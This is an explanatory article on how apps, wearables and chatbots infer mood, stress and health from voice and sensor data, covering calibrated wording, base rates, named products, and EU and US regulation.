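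> Your voice might suggest that your mood is a little lower than usual, but many things can affect a voice and this may not apply to you.

This sentence is too vague to prove wrong. It would fit a probability of 2% or 90%, so the user can't tell whether to do anything, but it still makes her think about low mood. It also adds a new claim, because "lower than usual" describes a change over time, and the model compared her with other people.

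A calibrated version is longer:

> The recording you made this morning got a score that is somewhat more common in people with symptoms of depression. Of every 100 users who get this result, about 17 score high on a standard depression questionnaire and 83 do not. Among all our users, about 10 in 100 score high. A cold, a bad night or a noisy room could also affect the result. You know better than this app how you have been feeling. If you want to check, you can answer the questionnaire's eight questions, and your answers will replace this estimate. You can also mark the result as wrong or turn voice analysis off.

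The first sentence states the observation so that the user knows the claim is based on one recording, not on her messages or her movements. The 17 and the 83 appear together so that she doesn't have to work out for herself that most people with this result are below the cut-off. The 10 in 100 is the figure for the comparison group. It lets her see that the recording has changed the estimate only a little, whereas 17 alone could seem either alarming or trivial.

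She can check the other explanations, such as whether she has a cold, which she couldn't do with "Many things can affect a voice." The questionnaire lets her replace a weak measurement with a much better one, and the button lets her mark the result as wrong even if she doesn't want to answer questions about her mood.

The message names a questionnaire instead of a disorder because fewer than 17 of the 100 would be likely to have major depression.

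None of this helps if the 17 is wrong, as it would be if the app's users had a different base rate or if the model failed on them as it did on the pregnant women in Wiley and colleagues' study. Developers who have not checked the number among their own users should leave it out, but there is little reason to send the message without it.

Even if its number were correct, this message would go to 380 of every 1,000 users, 315 of whom would score below the cut-off. An increase from 10 in 100 to 17 in 100 is probably not enough to justify raising the subject of depression with all of them. The system could make better use of the same estimate by asking "How have you been feeling over the past two weeks?" and showing the longer text to anyone who wants to know why they were asked. Users would then answer before seeing the inference, so their answers could still be used to check the model.

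The wording itself needs to be tested, and the developer can do this inexpensively by showing each version to a few hundred people and asking, "Out of 100 people who get this message, how many do you think score high on a depression questionnaire?" If people typically answer 60 for the calibrated version and the true number is quite different, the message has misled them even though every number in it is correct.

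## Products in use and the rules that apply to them

Garmin and Google tell people who wear their watches how stressed or recovered they are, without naming any disorder. Kintsugi's commercial voice software reported signs of depression and anxiety to clinicians rather than to the people speaking. Chatbots can now read years of watch data and will grade the owner's health on request. European and American rules treat these messages quite differently, but neither set requires a company to show that its probabilities are right.

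### Stress and recovery scores

Garmin's *Heart Rate Variability and Stress Level*, a page from a watch manual, divides the stress score into four bands, in which "76 to 100 is a high stress state". The page makes this claim about the wearer's state without giving an accuracy figure or margin of error. It does list exercise, sleep, nutrition and general life stress as influences, so a careful reader could think of other explanations for a reading of 80.

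The bands make the score look more exact than it is. A wearer's label changes from "medium" to "high" when the score rises from 75 to 76, but in the study by Siepe and colleagues, time of day alone shifted scores by about 19 points.

Another independent test, *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025), found that heart rate was more strongly linked to people's own stress ratings than any other physiological measure, while Garmin's score had "only marginal predictive value". The score uses heart rate, so its formula may be losing useful information. The researchers still consider the score indicative of mental stress, which could be true if it responds to demanding situations without tracking how stressful people find them.

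Google makes a narrower claim for Fitbit's stress management score, which it says shows how the body responds to stress. Users can also record how stressed they feel and compare that with the score.

Google's readiness score is "a daily snapshot of your body's recovery status", based on heart-rate variability, resting heart rate and recent sleep. Google warns that physiology, movement and device position affect the accuracy of heart-rate tracking. The warning does not cover the inference from heartbeats to "recovery", which could be wrong even with a perfect sensor.

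### Voice screening for clinicians

Kintsugi described its product to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, in November 2025. According to its slides, *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, the software analysed 20 seconds of speech during a telehealth call, then gave "a gentle cue for the clinician to explore further". The cue concerned a disorder, but the patient did not see it, and Kintsugi presented this as an advantage. The clinician could ask questions before anyone worried the patient.

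Kintsugi reported testing the software against the SCID-5, a structured interview by a clinician, instead of the questionnaire used in its earlier published study. The slides list a lower bound of 75% for both sensitivity and specificity, but it is unclear whether this was a result or a target. According to the slides, 35% of people would get no verdict, up from 20% in the published study.

Suppose clinics used the software on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom had depression, and it gave no verdict for 35% of patients both with and without depression. It would give a verdict for 65 patients with depression and 585 without. At 75% sensitivity and specificity, clinicians would receive about 195 cues, of which about 49 (25%) would be correct. They would receive no cue for about half of the 100 patients with depression.

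Kintsugi claimed a 15-fold increase in screening by comparing the 65% of patients who get a result from its tool with the fewer than 4% of US primary care visits that now include screening. This comparison doesn't show how many people the tool correctly identifies.

The slides also give a kappa of 0.28 for the SCID-5, apparently as evidence that unreliable interviews limit how accurate any tool can appear. But that figure matches the DSM-5 field trials, which tested ordinary clinical interviews. Agreement was much better in earlier tests of the SCID-5 itself, which weakens the argument.

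Kintsugi closed early in 2026. In its farewell statement, the company said it had "navigated the rigorous path of FDA De Novo Clearance", which a reader could easily take to mean that the FDA cleared its product. De Novo is the FDA's route for devices with no authorised predecessor. *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026), by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, reports that Kintsugi spent four years and $16 million on regulatory work but never filed its application, so the FDA neither cleared nor rejected the product.

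Kintsugi's open model has outlived the company, so anyone can still build it into an app.

### The same record, different grades

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) reports that users can connect it to medical records and to apps such as Apple Health. Later that month, the columnist Geoff Fowler described his test of it in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026). He gave the chatbot 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements and asked it to grade his heart health.

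The chatbot gave Fowler an F. His doctor disagreed, and thought his risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurer probably wouldn't pay for a further test. When Fowler questioned the grade, the chatbot replied that it was "a blunt, heuristic readout from device-only data". The grade rose to D after he connected his medical records, and varied between F and B when he repeated the question. Anthropic's Claude, given the same task, gave grades between C and B-.

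F and B are three grades apart, so whatever Fowler's true grade was, at least one of them was wrong by a grade and a half or more.

OpenAI could not reproduce the swings in the grade. It suggested that ChatGPT may weigh the connected data sources slightly differently in each conversation, and said it was working to make answers more stable before a wider release. Anthropic replied that some variation is inherent in chatbots. MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* (2026) notes that ChatGPT's grade came with a disclosure that it was based only on watch data. The disclosure is a fair defence of the first F, but it doesn't explain why the grade kept changing on the same data.

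Averaging many answers would make the grade steadier but not necessarily more accurate. Both chatbots gave weight to the watch's estimate of VO2 max, the most oxygen a body can use during exercise. Independent researchers have found that this estimate is 13% too low on average. Fowler's recorded resting heart rate also jumped whenever he bought a new watch, and ChatGPT treated the jumps as real changes in his health. A perfectly consistent chatbot could repeat both mistakes every time. PULSE probably repeated its own mistakes in the same way, since majority voting hardly improved its predictions.

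Fowler was one user asking about his heart, and both products may have changed since January. Nobody seems to have published a similar test of verdicts about mood, although it would be easy to run. A developer could submit the same two weeks of data 20 times and compare the answers. If 12 were "low mood" and eight were "no sign of low mood", a user whose app ran the analysis only once would see one of these answers and not know that they varied.

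Both companies say that their chatbots cannot diagnose or replace a doctor, but the chatbots still graded Fowler's heart. They could have declined, as they did when asked to predict the age at which he would die.

### Support before the user asks

Some apps already contact users without waiting for a question. Wysa and Youper check in every day on a schedule, and EliteHRV and CuesHub can send an alert when a wearable detects stress, according to *Emotion-Aware Digital Twin for a Large Language Model-Based Personalized Therapy Solution*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Ottawa (Al Ghoul, 2026).

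Al Ghoul's own system, UbiMyTherapist, would combine such alerts with a chatbot. It would estimate the user's emotions from a watch, store them with the user's medical history, and offer help when it detected distress. A driver might hear a short breathing exercise, while someone at home might get a guided meditation. The system would be acting on a claim about the user's state, but the description of this mode gives no minimum confidence level for intervening.

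The prototype covered in *Researchers built an AI therapist that reads your smartwatch and earbuds* (Popa, 2026) used only text and answered only when the user wrote first. It left out the unprompted mode, so it did not detect distress "before you ask for help", although the headline describes the system as doing so.

Twenty-four people compared the prototype with three versions of GPT-4o and rated it higher for empathy and personalisation. But the emotional records it used were simulated to match scripted scenarios, so it always had the correct emotion. The study suggests that correct information about someone's emotions improves a chatbot's replies, but it cannot show what happens when the watch gets the emotion wrong.

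Al Ghoul tested the emotion models separately, on pulse data from 28 people who read a book, did stressful arithmetic and relaxed in a virtual beach scene. On people left out of training, the AUCs were 0.68 for arousal, 0.69 for pleasantness and 0.70 for relaxation. These figures are probably a little high, because each is the best result from 12 model designs compared on the same data. For arousal, the designs ranged from 0.54 to 0.68. Emotions are also likely to be harder to infer in everyday life than during six-minute laboratory tasks.

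The University of Ottawa's announcement, *uOttawa researchers build mental health assistant powered by AI*, quotes Al Ghoul as saying the results confirmed that "integrating real-time emotional context makes a real difference". The study could not confirm that because it used no real-time emotional data. The announcement lists live interventions triggered by a watch as a future plan.

### European rules on emotion recognition

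The EU's AI Act has special rules for emotion recognition. *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, explains that the term means identifying or inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. Voice recordings and heart data can count as biometric data. A phone's location probably does not, so an app that infers depression from location alone may fall outside these rules, even though the inference is just as personal.

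The strictest rule is Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which since 2 February 2025 has prohibited AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons (Technology's Legal Edge, *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace*, 2025). The exception is narrow, and under the European Commission's guidelines a system to detect burnout or depression at work or school remains prohibited. An employer that gave staff watches and looked at their stress scores would therefore probably break the law, but an employee could buy the same watch and check their own scores.

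The AI Act allows emotion recognition outside work and school but classes it as high-risk, according to William Fry's *Part 2 AI Act Articles 50(3) and 50(4) Transparency Obligations*. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and their makers to declare that accuracy in the instructions for use. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

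The European Commission's *Article 50* requires anyone who deploys emotion recognition professionally to tell the people exposed to it that it is operating, clearly and no later than their first exposure. This rule has applied since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. If voice screening for depression counts as emotion recognition, a European clinic would have to tell patients it was using software like Kintsugi's.

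The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that deployers who must tell people about an emotion recognition system need not reveal its purpose. A notice that "this call uses emotion recognition" could satisfy the rule without mentioning depression or how often the software is wrong.

### The American line between wellness and medicine

In the United States, the rules depend mainly on what the maker claims the product does. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), non-binding guidance issued in January, exempts low-risk products that promote a healthy lifestyle from the checks that apply to medical devices. Claims about managing stress or tracking sleep qualify. A maker may also claim that tracking sleep, work and exercise "may help living well with anxiety", but not that it helps treat an anxiety disorder.

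A wearable product loses the exemption if its advertising or screens refer to specific diseases or diagnostic thresholds. An exempt product may suggest seeing a professional if it names no condition and does not call the reading abnormal. The table applies these rules to five possible messages. The FDA has not ruled on any of them, so the classifications are interpretations.

| Message | Probable status | Reason |
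|---|---|---|
| "You slept about five hours" | Wellness | Tracks sleep |
| "Your stress is high today" | Wellness | Concerns stress, not a disorder |
| "It may help to talk to a health professional" | Wellness | Names no condition |
| "Of every 100 users with this result, about 17 score high on a depression questionnaire" | Medical device | Names a condition and uses a diagnostic threshold |
| "You may have depression" | Medical device | Names a condition |

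"Your stress is high today" needs no FDA review and is almost impossible to prove wrong, while a message about depression that includes a checkable number probably does need review. Demanding evidence for claims about depression is reasonable, but it gives companies an incentive to avoid the cost of review by removing the number and keeping the inference.

The FDA's guidance requires validation for sensor readings that mimic values used in clinics, such as blood pressure. Garmin's stress score uses a 0 to 100 scale that clinics do not use, so this requirement probably does not apply to it. The FDA also states that the exemption does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

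The rules for chatbots are less clear. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) notes that the guidance does not specifically address AI-enabled products. In January, FDA commissioner Marty Makary said the agency would not shut down a tool like ChatGPT over one inaccurate result (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026), but he insisted on FDA review for AI that makes medical or clinical claims. OpenAI and Anthropic maintain that their chatbots only provide information.

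FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) reports that by November 2025 the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but none that used generative AI for mental health. At the meeting, where Kintsugi spoke, the committee's outside experts considered what it would take to let software diagnose and treat depression without a clinician. They wanted its diagnoses to agree closely with clinicians' and wanted a way to stop or refer the user when its output was uncertain.

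That advice was not binding. Neither the FDA's wellness guidance nor Article 50 requires calibration evidence or a statement of uncertainty, and Article 15's duty to declare accuracy does not mention calibration. Even Kintsugi's talks with the FDA about a medical device, according to its slides, covered minimum sensitivity and specificity but not calibration.

### Early help and false alarms

The makers' best argument is that people often wouldn't be screened otherwise. A voice tool or a watch takes almost no effort to use, so people who never fill in a questionnaire might still get help. In the DISCOVER trial, telling people their questionnaire results did not reduce depression, but that finding may not apply to software that alerts a clinician, who can act on the alert.

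Companies also argue that regulation is too slow. Kintsugi urged the FDA not to delay progress by pursuing perfection, and the company's closure after four years of talks somewhat supports its argument. A representative of Slingshot AI, which makes the wellness chatbot Ash, told the same committee that existing rules already address the main risks of low-risk products.

Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, called the line between wellness tools and mental health devices flawed because a vulnerable user can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. An app's legal category depends on the company's claims and does not change if the user becomes more ill.

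In *Beyond Detection*, Chen and Zhao object to the whole approach. Citing 24 recent studies, they argue that researchers treat scattered sensor signals as objective truth and overlook how people experience their own distress. They chose the studies to support a critical argument, so the paper cannot show how common the mistake is. In Leiden University's summary, Eiko Fried, who worked on the student watch study, also questions whether "objective" is the right word for wearable data. He would still use the data, but suggests combining them with people's own reports.

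The case for early help is strongest for people who have already had depression. ICT&health's *Wearables offer early warning of depression relapse* (2026) describes research at McMaster University in which disrupted sleep and activity recorded at the wrist signalled a higher risk of relapse weeks or months ahead. About 60% of people with major depression have another episode within five years, so the base rate of depression is much higher in this group than among the general public.

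Even so, most monthly alerts would be wrong. If the risk were spread evenly over the five years, about 1.5% of people would relapse in any given month. An alert with a sensitivity and specificity of 75% would then be right about 4% of the time. Over a year, the risk is about 17%, and an alert with the same sensitivity and specificity would be right 38% of the time. A yearly warning could help a patient and doctor decide how closely to keep in touch, but not when to act.

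Frequent false alarms also make people stop paying attention. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association told the FDA committee that clinicians often ignore dashboard alerts when there are too many.

Larger projects may provide better evidence. *USC researchers to develop AI-powered platform to predict depression* (Keck School of Medicine of USC, 2026) announces a study, funded by a US government health research agency, that will record brain activity, sleep and phone use in students with depression. All the students will attend one university, so any resulting model will still need testing elsewhere.
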